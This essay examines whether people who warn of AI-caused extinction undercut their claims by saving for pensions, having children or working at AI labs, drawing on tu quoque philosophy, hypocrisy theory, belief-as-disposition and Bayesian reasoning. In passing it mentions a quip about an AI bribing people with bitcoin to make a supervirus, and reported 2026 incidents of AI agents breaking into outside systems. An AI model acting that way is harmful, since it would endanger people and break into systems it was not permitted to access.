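# The argument that people who warn of AI catastrophe do not act as if they believe it

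## What is the charge, and who makes it?

Some computer scientists, company executives and writers warn of an AI catastrophe, in which artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them work outside the AI industry and others inside it, including at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Many critics respond to how these people live rather than to their arguments, pointing out that they take jobs at AI companies, raise children and pay into pensions. The critics charge that people who warn of AI catastrophe do not behave as though they believe it, and that this counts against them or against their view.

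Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has written about hearing a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct within ten years or so. The professor was funny about it, and explained how an AI might use bitcoin to bribe people into making a supervirus. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education and his own retirement, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom conceded that this was none of his business, but he guessed that the professor saw the point of the questions and did not want to admit that his views had "no effect at all on how he lived his life".

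Bloom observed only that the professor declined to discuss his savings with someone he had just met. He did not find out whether the professor had a pension. Still, the question is awkward for anyone who claims 99%, and critics now put versions of it to people who claim far less.

### Four versions

Versions of the charge differ in the conduct critics point to. One is that people who warn of catastrophe keep building the technology. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagined a door-to-door salesman whose microwave oven has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race, and asked why anybody would make something they thought had a 25 percent chance of wiping out their own species. The 25 percent figure comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Smith could think of two reasons: the builders expect someone else to do it if they don't, or they hope the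 technology will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

Another version of the charge concerns children. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, in The Spectator, reports that some otherwise intelligent people who think AI catastrophe very likely argue that there is no point in having children or planning much for the future. Their argument can be used to accuse other worried people of insincerity. If the belief makes having children pointless, a parent who professes it seems not to hold it.

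The version of the charge about money is the most widespread, probably because almost everyone has some savings to compare. The Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks, half-jokingly, why anyone should invest in a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that all humans will be dead by the next football World Cup. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a sharper form of the charge by challenging worried people to bet against the stock market.

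Finally, critics point to the lack of drastic action by people who warn of catastrophe. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, some readers replied that nobody who believed that would merely post about it. Goedecke summarises their view in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*: if you really believed this, "you'd be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter".

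### Three conclusions

Critics draw at least three conclusions from the charge, often without saying which. They may conclude that the speaker is insincere, that he is less confident than he claims, or that the risk is not real. The first two could both be true of Bloom's professor without changing the risk to humanity.

Insincerity means saying something one does not believe. To show that people who warn of AI catastrophe are insincere, a critic has to rule out that they believe the warning but fail to act on it, as many people do with their beliefs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself worried, wrote in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that many people who learn of the risk keep it separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if it did not exist. These people are not lying when they warn of the danger. Mowshowitz thought they were making a mistake, though not the worst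 one available.

Judging that a speaker is less confident than he claims requires some idea of what a confident person would do differently. A reader's comment on Thing of Things' *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* shows how hard that is to determine. The reader had seen a list of changes that people made to their lives because they expected powerful AI soon, found them mundane next to "literal world doom", and wondered whether social pressure had led people to tell others, and themselves, that they believed it. The reader also gave reasons to doubt this inference. People may lack social permission to do anything stranger, uncertainty about the timing makes bold moves risky, and holidays and childcare may really be the best use of a short future.

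The conduct of people who warn of catastrophe, such as whether they save for a pension, bears on the risk itself only if their belief was part of the evidence for it, as it is for a listener who takes a researcher's word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, treats the speaker's conduct and the risk as separate questions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and credits him with showing what people at the companies think, but flatly rejects the prospect of extinction by 2030. A critic can therefore argue that the risk is small without calling anyone a hypocrite, but needs evidence about AI to do so.

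### How worried the worried are

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, as a number from 0 to 1. People who discuss AI risk call their credence in AI catastrophe their p(doom), an abbreviation Goedecke dates to around 2010. They have different events and deadlines in mind when they use the term. Smith reports the figures below for Amodei and for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes those of the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend).

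| Who | Figure | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | about 2% | human extinction from AI | no date |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Shlegeris | maybe 20% | AI problems end normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | within a year |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |
| Bloom's professor | 99% | human extinction | ten years or so |

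The Irish Times column attributes to a whistleblower the claim that extinction by 2030 is more than 10% likely, but it seems to have combined two people's claims. Coxon, the whistleblower, wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave the figure of more than 10%, for the next ten years. The six extra years matter to somebody deciding about a pension.

The choice of event matters even more. In a forum discussion in 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying the two (0.35 × 0.25) gives roughly 9% for extinction by that route. A critic could accurately cite 35% for takeover or 9% for extinction.

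Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, are at the top of the range and put the probability of AI catastrophe above 95%. They are the best-known voices on the subject, but the people who run AI safety organisations mostly give lower estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people said 70% or more.

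The question did not mention AI, so some answers may include nuclear war or pandemics. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The organisers had invited people who already thought the subject important, which one commenter on the results called an echo chamber. If anything, that selection pushes the figures upward, which makes their distance from Yudkowsky and Soares's view more significant. The median respondent thinks humanity is three times as likely to reach 2100 still in charge of its affairs as not, so asking that person about a pension is a much weaker challenge than asking Bloom's professor.

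Most AI researchers do not seem to be preoccupied with catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. The team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers, 7.6% of whom at least began the questionnaire, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three topics. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, and alignment and control in a further 4.0%.

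O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to a debate dominated by a few prominent voices, and within limits it is. They asked respondents for their main worry, which is different from a probability. A researcher might think extinction 10% likely and still write "misinformation" because she sees misinformation every day. Smith reproduces a 2023 survey in which about a third of some 800 published researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of at least 10%. Both results can be true of the same population, though O'Donovan and colleagues object to the 2023 survey because they think asking experts for such probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The London answers also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. However, Karanam,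 who did most of the team's sorting, adds in the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in industry as in academia.

The survey matters to the work version of the charge because critics often treat "the people building AI" as one person who says one thing and does another. An engineer who trains models and thinks talk of extinction is nonsense is not acting against her beliefs. Coxon drew a similar distinction in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He addressed the common question of why people keep building what they fear, and said that many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while staff at Anthropic understood them well and were racing anyway. If he is right, the charge does not fit much of OpenAI's staff, because it applies only to people who both hold the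 belief and do the work.

### The suspicion that the warnings are publicity

Anyone who calls a warning insincere should explain why the speaker would give it. The usual explanation is publicity, and Coxon's resignation drew many versions of that charge. Coxon, 27, had worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage where a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the posts had more than 125 million views. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

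Goedecke found readers variously explaining the thread as a campaign for regulation, as self-promotion, and as a way to raise AI companies' share prices. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, makes the charge more generally: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The motives don't fit together well. Campaigning for heavy regulation of the industry is an odd way to raise its valuation, unless one thinks that regulation would shut out smaller rivals.

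In support of the regulation theory, Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out that three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted the thread within 15 minutes, and that in 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds such advocacy and has invested in Anthropic. The article concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what Coxon said. The scholarship arguably helps him. It came from a programme for people concerned with the long-term future, about a year before he began his three years at the two companies, which suggests that he had the concern first. Coxon said that he left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest only after six. Townhall's sources put his stay at under two months, which would also leave him with no Anthropic shares.

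In a subtler version of the charge, warnings advertise the product whatever the speaker intends. Religion News Service quotes the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." It also cites the writer Adam Becker, who says the sincere and the "grifters" end up serving the same interests. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. These may be good reasons to distrust the industry's account of its own power. But Ball's companies seem to believe what they say, and Becker allows that some doomsayers are sincere, so neither argument can show that a given speaker is lying. Smith thinks the warnings make terrible advertising.

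Goedecke answers the publicity theory by pointing out that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers since at least 2008 arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. He and others kept writing about it for years when the subject was science fiction and there was no share price to raise. Goedecke writes that people with "more than two decades' history" of spelling out what they believe have earned the right to be treated as sincere, though he finds their conclusion too silly to believe. Other sceptics have also conceded that they are sincere. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), critical of the AI safety camp, granted that "these people are serious".

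The argument is strong for Yudkowsky and the circle that formed around him. It is weaker for executives who began using the language of AI catastrophe after they had something to sell, and the history of each has to be examined separately. The evidence on Altman is mixed. Smith quotes a 2016 New Yorker profile in which Altman listed an AI "that attacks us" among the disasters he was preparing for with guns, gold, gas masks and land in Big Sur. The profile appeared years before ChatGPT but after Altman had helped found OpenAI.

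Wennerberg accepts that the researchers Hubinger and Shlegeris are sincere, but he is bothered by how little their belief seems to weigh on them. He writes that Hubinger mentioned the possible death of everyone in the tone of "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris buried his estimate of a one-in-five chance of disaster within a year under paragraphs of dry qualifiers.

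## Does a person's conduct bear on whether their claim is true?

A father tells his son never to smoke because smoking kills, and the son points out that his father smokes. Logicians call the son's reply a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"). He rejects a claim, or the argument for it, because the person making it does not live by it.

The son's reply does not show that smoking is harmless. Whether smoking kills depends on what tobacco smoke does to the body, which the father's smoking does not change. To conclude from his father's habit that cigarettes are safe, the son would need a further premise, such as that his father knows the medical facts and would never act against them, which is false of many smokers.

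In *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, Govier (1981) called it a blatant fallacy to conclude that a principle is false because a person who advocates it does not follow it. A principle about what people in general should do does not depend on what one individual does. But she doubted that people often argue so crudely. Most people feel something close to rage when a person lectures them on a rule he ignores, and she suspected that a better argument lay behind the feeling. In her version, a person who does not follow the principle he advocates probably does not take it seriously, so others need not take his advocacy seriously. Any reason they have to follow the principle does not at present come from him.

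One of Govier's examples is a 1978 strike by outdoor workers in Calgary, who settled after seven weeks for a raise of 7.5 to 8 percent. The city's aldermen had told them that wages had to stay low to control inflation. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a 48 percent raise. Govier thought the furious workers had a point. They could no longer accept the principle of wage restraint from the aldermen, though inflation still mattered. An economist with no seat on the council could still have made the same case for restraint, and the workers would have had to answer it.

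Govier allows that someone who breaks his own rule may be hypocritical, unserious or weak-willed, but she immediately concludes that he does not take the rule seriously. This step is weak, because a father who has tried six times to quit smoking takes its danger seriously.

The charge against people who warn of AI catastrophe has an additional gap. Both of the arguments above begin with somebody who advocates a course of action, but "AI could kill everyone" is a prediction, not advice about pensions. Bloom's professor gave his audience a forecast, and Bloom brought up the savings. The critic has to supply and defend the premise that anyone who believed the prediction would stop saving. The work version of the charge comes closest to the classic form, at least where an AI company's employee also says that nobody should be building the technology.

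### When conduct counts

Aikin's *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008) examines in more detail when a speaker's conduct is relevant. Aikin starts from a principle he calls "Actions Speak Louder than Words", which holds that someone who says people ought to do something but does not do it is either not committed to what he said or committed to its opposite. People who rely on an authority want the authority's real opinion, so an insincere speaker is not an authority on the matter.

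The principle as stated applies to too many people, so Aikin restricts it. The speaker's circumstances must resemble those his advice covers. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up late himself applies no double standard, because adults need less sleep. The lapses must also be habitual, since a vegetarian who gives in once to exceptionally good barbecue is weak but still sincere. They must occur close in time to the advice and be the speaker's own mature choices, so an atheist's childhood as an altar boy does not count against him.

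These restrictions rule out some instances of the charge. A researcher who had children before she heard of AI risk did not contradict herself by having them. But an executive who wants rivals to stop training larger models while his own company trains them applies a double standard, unless he can name a difference between the companies that is relevant to the danger.

Conduct bears more directly on advice that is presented as practical. If someone says that everybody can and should live a certain way, but regularly doesn't despite having the means, that is some evidence that people can't reasonably live that way. Aikin takes this idea from the conservative critic Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they don't work for liberals, and connects it to the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If a campaigner tells every engineer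 at an AI company to resign but stays in such a job himself for years, his colleagues have some reason to think that resigning is harder than he claims, but no new reason to think that the technology is safe.

Even as evidence that advice is hard to follow, a person's failure to follow it is weak when the advice needs many people to act together. Aikin imagines a train robbery in which the passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but a passenger who rushed him alone would get shot. Someone who urges everybody to rush and stays in his seat when nobody moves is not a hypocrite. People who warn about AI often ask for collective action too, such as regulation that binds every company at once. The comparison is a weaker defense for those who work in the industry. The seated passenger does not help the robber, but an engineer who waits for a collective halt keeps building what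 he wants halted, and he would lose his salary by resigning, not his life.

Aikin also thinks that hypocrisy can strengthen a speaker's case, an argument he calls "tu quoque judo". A father who cannot stop smoking is evidence that smoking is addictive, which is part of what he told his son. Al Gore flies while warning about carbon emissions, and if even a rich and motivated man cannot avoid flying, governments and industry have done little to provide alternatives. The same reply applies to Coxon's remark about Anthropic's staff racing ahead. If part of his warning is that competition drives people to build what they fear, their conduct illustrates it. But their conduct does not support the claim that what they are building could kill everyone.

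Conduct can also bear on the facts when the speaker knows something that the hearers do not. Suppose a city's water engineer announces that the supply is safe but drinks only bottled water at home. Her habit does not affect the water, but residents would be foolish to ignore it, because she has seen the test results. Aikin makes a related point when he calls inconsistency "meta evidence" about a speaker's arguments. It suggests that the issue is less simple than the arguments make it look, perhaps because the speaker has picked only the favourable evidence. With AI, this applies mainly to people inside the companies, who see new systems and their test results before anyone else. If they consistently behaved in ways that made sense only if the danger were small, an outsider could reasonably wonder what they had seen. How a professor who works from published papers manages his savings is weaker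 evidence, because he has far less private knowledge.

### Checking the reasons or taking someone's word

One objection to Aikin's account is that if a critic cannot fault a speaker's argument, there seems to be no need to discuss the speaker's character. A critic who brings up character may simply be losing, and the habit penalizes people socially for having views at all. Aikin accepts that this happens, but he replies that bad arguments easily pass for good ones among people who do not know the field, so a hearer with reason to think the speaker insincere may reasonably distrust the argument too.

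The objection has force for hearers who rely on the speaker's word, but not for those who can check the argument themselves. A valid proof is valid no matter who presents it, so someone who can check every step doesn't need the speaker to be sincere. Testimony is worth something only if the speaker believes what he says and is in a position to know it, so his sincerity and confidence are part of the evidence for someone who relies on it. Most people who hear a warning about AI are somewhere in between. They can follow the outline of the argument but cannot judge some of its premises, such as how well engineers could control a system more capable than themselves.

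When a scientist reports a p(doom), a lay person has little to go on except the scientist's word. Amodei's figure of 25%, for example, comes without a calculation, and even someone who has read the arguments for AI risk could not derive 25% from them rather than 5% or 60%. Anyone who raises their own estimate on hearing such a number does so because of who said it, and can reasonably ask whether that person believes it.

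The same goes for the popular argument that AI might kill everyone because even the people building it think so, which rests entirely on the builders' authority. Aikin also argues that if one person relies on another's authority, and a critic shows that the authority is insincere, the first person's claim loses its support even if he has been honest himself. A campaigner who quotes Amodei therefore has to defend Amodei's sincerity. Explaining why advanced systems might escape human control avoids this problem, to the extent that the audience can follow the explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares offer both a probability and a book of reasons, so a reader who ignores the probability still has to address the reasons.

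Discrediting a person who warns of AI catastrophe also weakens the claim less than critics tend to assume. Suppose a woman thinks AI catastrophe is 5% likely, hears a scientist she respects say 50%, and moves to 15%. If she later learns that he made his figure up, she should go back to about 5%. She has no reason to go to zero unless his conduct shows that he privately thinks there is no danger and he is well placed to know. If she learns only that he exaggerated and that his real estimate is 20%, she still has reason to worry more than she did before he spoke.

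Someone who relies on scientists' judgment about AI risk is unlikely to depend on only one of them. Fifty-nine people gave figures at the Summit on Existential Security, and evidence that one of them was insincere would give little reason to doubt the other fifty-eight. However, their answers are not all independent, since people in a small field read and talk to each other. If many of them took their view from one person, doubts about that person would matter more.

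### Hypocrisy, weakness of will and change of mind

Critics often call people who warn of AI catastrophe hypocrites, but a gap between what people say and what they do has several possible causes. *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will* (1999) notes that hypocrisy, weakness of will and change of mind typically all involve such a gap, yet they do not seem morally equivalent.

Isserow and Klein's *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) defines hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgments and their actions. In the paper, a moral authority is someone whose moral pronouncements a community takes especially seriously, so that people ask her for guidance, let her settle borderline cases and care about her disapproval. Anyone can claim a little of this authority just by criticising others. An animal-rights campaigner who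 condemns meat eaters but secretly eats bacon loses it, and a single lapse may be enough. The people she condemned can fairly tell her that she is in no position to condemn them. Isserow and Klein stress that her judgment may still be correct, but she now has only her reasons to support it.

Aikin, by contrast, does not count one lapse as hypocrisy. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the two views are about different things. A person can lose the standing to blame others through one act, but it usually takes a pattern to show that she never believed what she said.

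Isserow and Klein distinguish moral authority from knowledge, and cite experiments suggesting that ethics professors live up to their stated moral views no better than other professors do. A scientist who says that AI catastrophe is 20% likely is claiming to know something, not making a moral criticism, and losing moral authority does not make him ignorant. If he also tells engineers that it is wrong to build AI while he consults for an AI company, he is claiming the standing to blame them, and they can reject that claim. Speakers can also give up that standing in advance. According to Isserow and Klein, a preface such as "I'm not in a position to criticize" removes much of the condemnation. An employee who says that he works on AI himself before describing the danger is therefore mostly making a factual claim.

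*Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that hypocrisy is always either deception or akrasia, the philosophers' term for weakness of will, and not a distinct kind of wrong. The hypocrite either misreports what he values or sincerely holds a belief and fails to act on it. A man who thinks gambling is wrong, campaigns against it and occasionally places a bet may be deceiving nobody, and may even admit to the bets as a warning to others.

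This account is more useful for the charge about AI because it makes the critic say whether the speaker is deceptive or weak-willed. A deceptive warning has no value as testimony, but a weak-willed speaker's warning may be perfectly good, like that of a smoker who scolds his children for smoking. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* nevertheless holds that weak-willed people make poor witnesses, because others suspect them of lying and have reason to doubt the sincerity or truth of what they assert. That suspicion is understandable when an observer can't tell whether a speaker is deceptive or weak-willed. Once he knows the speaker is weak-willed, he has no remaining reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity, and an inability to resist a bet is poor evidence that someone is wrong about gambling. The people Mowshowitz described, who keep the risk apart from the rest of their thinking, are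 weak-willed witnesses of this kind.

Some people act against a rule they preach because they think it does not apply to them. The same paper gives the example of someone who believes that smoking marijuana is immoral except to relieve pain from certain medical conditions, and who has one of those conditions. He may be mistaken about the exception, but he is not a hypocrite, and he is a deceiver only if he pretends to believe in it. Employees who fear AI but say that their presence in the industry makes it safer claim the same sort of exception. Showing that their reasoning is bad would not show that they don't believe it.

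A person who changes their mind has less to explain. Isserow and Klein point out that someone whose moral views shift over time may have reconsidered carefully and need not lose authority as a result. Coxon has left the industry, so critics cannot accuse him of still doing the work he warns about. If he was already worried when he started, he may have changed his view of what that worry required of him.

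None of this explains why accusations of hypocrisy are so persuasive. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, suggest that condemning hypocrites keeps moral claims informative. They imagine a vegan organisation with a comfortable job to fill. Meat eaters can claim to be vegan as easily as vegans can, so the claim doesn't help the employer tell them apart. If people punish those who profess veganism and eat meat, lying becomes risky for meat eaters, while honest vegans risk almost nothing. Once the expected punishment is severe enough, only real vegans will make the claim, and the employer can rely on it.

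A norm that works like this has to apply whether or not the professed view is correct. Smokers and non-smokers alike object to a chain-smoker who preaches against smoking, and the right-wing commentators who attack Gore's house and flights normally see nothing wrong with large houses or private jets. Outrage at hypocrisy is therefore not evidence of whether the preaching was right. A reader who despises a well-paid AI engineer for talking about extinction may be enforcing a useful rule about honest speech, but he has not yet considered whether AI could cause extinction. Jeffers and Schaefer add that people also abuse the norm by accusing political opponents of hypocrisy to discredit them.

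### How far logic alone can take the critic

If people who warn of AI catastrophe do not act as if they believe it, it does not logically follow that the risk is not real, just as a father's smoking does not show that he is wrong to tell his son it is harmful. With further premises, a critic can use their conduct to discredit their testimony, or to infer that an insider has seen reassuring evidence. Neither would refute an argument about what AI systems could do.

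Conduct is a fact about the speaker, so it is at least relevant to whether the speaker is sincere. But a person who says that catastrophe is likely and lives an ordinary life may be lying, weak-willed, or convinced that his case is an exception. He may have changed his mind since the conduct in question. Or his belief may never have required him to live differently, in which case there is no inconsistency. The critic cannot tell which of these is true from the apparent mismatch alone, and needs other facts about the person, such as what he says in private and whether he regrets what he does.

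Whether a speaker's conduct shows that he is less confident than he claims depends on what someone with that level of confidence would do. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, describes the traditional view that a tu quoque reply is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument, and Bloom's question to the professor fits that description well. The professor could have said that he was saving for the 1% of cases in which humanity survives, that he had never thought about it, or that 99% was a figure of speech. Only the last answer would have conceded that he was less confident than he claimed. To conclude this without an answer, Bloom would have needed to know what the professor wanted from his money and whether he generally acted on his beliefs.

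Whether someone's conduct conflicts with their warning also depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Saving for a pension conflicts only with near-certainty of an early catastrophe, but building the technology needs a justification at much lower probabilities, because even a 2% chance of killing everyone would be a serious objection to most products. An AI executive therefore gains little by admitting that his real estimate is lower than the one he gave, unless it is very much lower.

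## How much does conduct reveal about what someone believes?

Bloom took the professor's evasiveness as a hint about what he believed. Other critics treat an unchanged life as proof. In March 2026 a blogger who had been reading forecasts that AI would make humans obsolete or kill them within a few years complained in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* that everyone who expects this still lives as they did five, ten or twenty years ago. The blogger argued similarly that anyone who truly believed death led to permanent ecstasy would yearn to die, and that hardly anybody does.

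The complaint relies on a theory of belief that philosophers have held in one form or another since the nineteenth century.

### Belief as readiness to act

Philosophers used to think of a belief as something a person feels. For Hume it was an especially vivid idea (Engel 2005, *Belief as a Disposition to Act*). The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, in *The Emotions and the Will*, first published in 1859, held instead that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions". One of his examples is a thirsty animal that runs towards a glint of water. The glint itself can't quench its thirst, so the animal must trust that water goes with it, and Bain calls this trust belief.

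He also applied the theory to danger. He thought that a person who is certain of a future evil acts with as much energy as if it had already arrived. If he was right, a professor who puts the chance of extinction at 99% should behave much like someone who can see it happening.

Bain noticed that there is some comfort in knowing the worst, because people can then either work against it or resign themselves to it. From the outside, a resigned believer may look just like an unbeliever. Bain also remarked that no threat could make him believe that three times four is six, because every bargain he struck would go wrong. But he thought people happily hold inconsistent opinions that they never have to act on, and gave religion and political theories as examples. Many opinions about AI catastrophe may be like this, sincere but with little influence on what people do.

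The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce learned Bain's definition at a discussion group called the Metaphysical Club, and thought that pragmatism, the school he founded, followed almost directly from it. According to Engel, Peirce added that a belief consists of possible behaviour, not actual behaviour. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous would jump back if a fire broke out next to him, and he still believes it in the years when no fire breaks out. A critic who relies on this theory therefore has to find an occasion on which the belief called for a particular act and check whether the person did it, because a normal-looking life isn't enough evidence of disbelief.

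Peirce distinguished full belief, on which a person will act in a vital crisis, from opinion, on which he will act only in minor matters. He thought pure science had nothing to do with action, and that scientists accepted their conclusions only provisionally. A researcher who reports a p(doom) of 20% might defend not acting on her estimate by calling it a provisional conclusion of this sort. That defense is much weaker if she also urges governments to act on the figure.

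A theory of credences, or degrees of belief, has to explain what it means to be 20% ready to act. Frank Ramsey at first took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. This assumed that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want, and he admitted that the assumption does not fit all the facts. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, rather than as a psychological quantity. People who maximise expected utility choose the act whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability, they value most. On that reading, a credence is a feature of how a person's choices fit together, and it would be a mistake to look for it in a single choice such as joining a pension scheme.

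### Beliefs, values and options

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from what they choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces this effort to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to base economics on observable choices alone, without utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of a person's choices. In its strongest form, revealed preference theory holds that a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices.

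An economist who watches a shopper usually assumes that she knows what she is buying, and infers what she wants. Critics who say that a researcher's pension reveals her real opinion of AI risk reason in the opposite direction, by assuming they know what she wants and inferring what she believes. Either inference fails if the assumption is wrong. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who assumes she knows what is on the spoon will conclude that she loves wasabi, and will probably predict her next meal badly. But an observer who knows she can't stand wasabi can work out that she has made a mistake.

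Beck takes such cases to show that preferences cannot simply be choices, because nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the chooser's beliefs. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, goes further and argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. Likewise, nobody can infer beliefs from choices without knowing the chooser's preferences. Choices also depend on the available options. A passenger who becomes convinced in mid-air that his plane will crash stays in his seat because he has nowhere else to go.

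A little algebra shows what a critic can infer when somebody fails to take a precaution. Let p be the person's credence in the harm, B the value to them of avoiding it, q the chance that the precaution would prevent it, and C what the precaution costs. A person who weighs costs and benefits takes the precaution when p × q × B is greater than C. If they don't take it, the critic can conclude only that

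p < C / (q × B)

(or that it is equal, if the person was indifferent).

Suppose a traveller says his plane will crash. Staying at home would certainly save his life, which he values at £3 million, but he would lose his £300 ticket. If he boards, he thinks the chance of a crash is below one in 10,000, so he can't have meant what he said.

Suppose that a woman who warns of AI catastrophe declines to give £10,000 to a group that campaigns for regulation. She and her critic agree that the gift has a one in a hundred million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If she cares only about her own life and values it at £3 million, the gift is worth 3p to her even if she is certain of catastrophe, so her refusal shows nothing about her credence. If she cares about everyone and values preventing the catastrophe at £10 trillion, her refusal implies a credence below 10%. (These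 amounts are invented.) The critic cannot tell from the refusal whether she is a selfish person who is sure of catastrophe or an altruist who doubts it. He has a stronger case against someone who claims to care deeply about humanity, if that claim is true.

### How much one act should change a listener's mind

People rarely calculate like this, and critics rarely know the quantities. A critic can still treat conduct as evidence and ask how much weight it deserves. Bayes' rule answers this, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

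odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the person is sincere, divided by its probability if they are not. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way.

In an example with invented numbers, a listener is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that a speaker sincerely expects AI catastrophe. She then learns that he pays into a pension, which she thinks 80% of sincere people in his position would do, and 95% of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1 and her confidence to about 77%.

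Suppose a man at an airport announces that his plane will crash, and a listener is 80% confident that he means it. Then he boards. She thinks only 1% of people who meant it would board, compared with 90% of people who were joking or trying to frighten someone. The likelihood ratio is about 0.011, so her confidence falls to about 4%.

| What the listener learns | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in sincerity, starting from 80% |
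|---|---|---|---|---|
| He pays into a pension | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 77% |
| He boards the plane he says will crash | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 4% |
| He gives up a large sum because of his belief | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | 99% |
| He does not give up a large sum | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 78% |

The last two rows show that a costly act can be strong evidence of sincerity even though its absence is only weak evidence of insincerity. Hardly anyone gives up a fortune for a belief they don't hold, so a person who does probably means it. But most sincere people don't give up a fortune either, so keeping the money is normal whether or not someone is sincere. The listener's average confidence over the two possibilities is still 80%, because the large increase is rare and the small decrease is common.

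A critic will dispute the numbers, especially the estimate that 80% of sincere people would pay into a pension. If only 20% would, learning about the pension should reduce the listener's confidence in the speaker's sincerity from 80% to about 46%, but the critic then has to explain why so few would. The listener's starting confidence also matters. Under the original figures, a listener who starts at 20% falls to about 17%, so her disagreement with a more trusting listener has little to do with the pension.

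Conduct can also be evidence of how confident a sincere person is. Suppose that 30% of people who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 99% would pay into a pension, as would 90% of people who put it at 20%. Paying in would then be evidence for the lower estimate, by a ratio of 3 to 1. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, suggests in *You can't really bet on doom* that someone who thinks doom inevitable may as well empty their pension and remortgage their house to enjoy the next five years. Few people would think this sensible at 20%. But whether someone pays into a pension cannot help distinguish an estimate of 2% from one of 20%, because people at either level would mostly keep paying in.

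A critic might point to many ordinary acts at once, such as paying into a pension, taking out a mortgage, joining a gym and planting a slow-growing fruit tree. Ten independent pieces of evidence as strong as the pension would reduce the listener's confidence from 80% to about 42%. But the acts are not independent, either among sincere people or among insincere people. Someone who decides to carry on as normal will probably do all ten, so after the first few the rest add very little.

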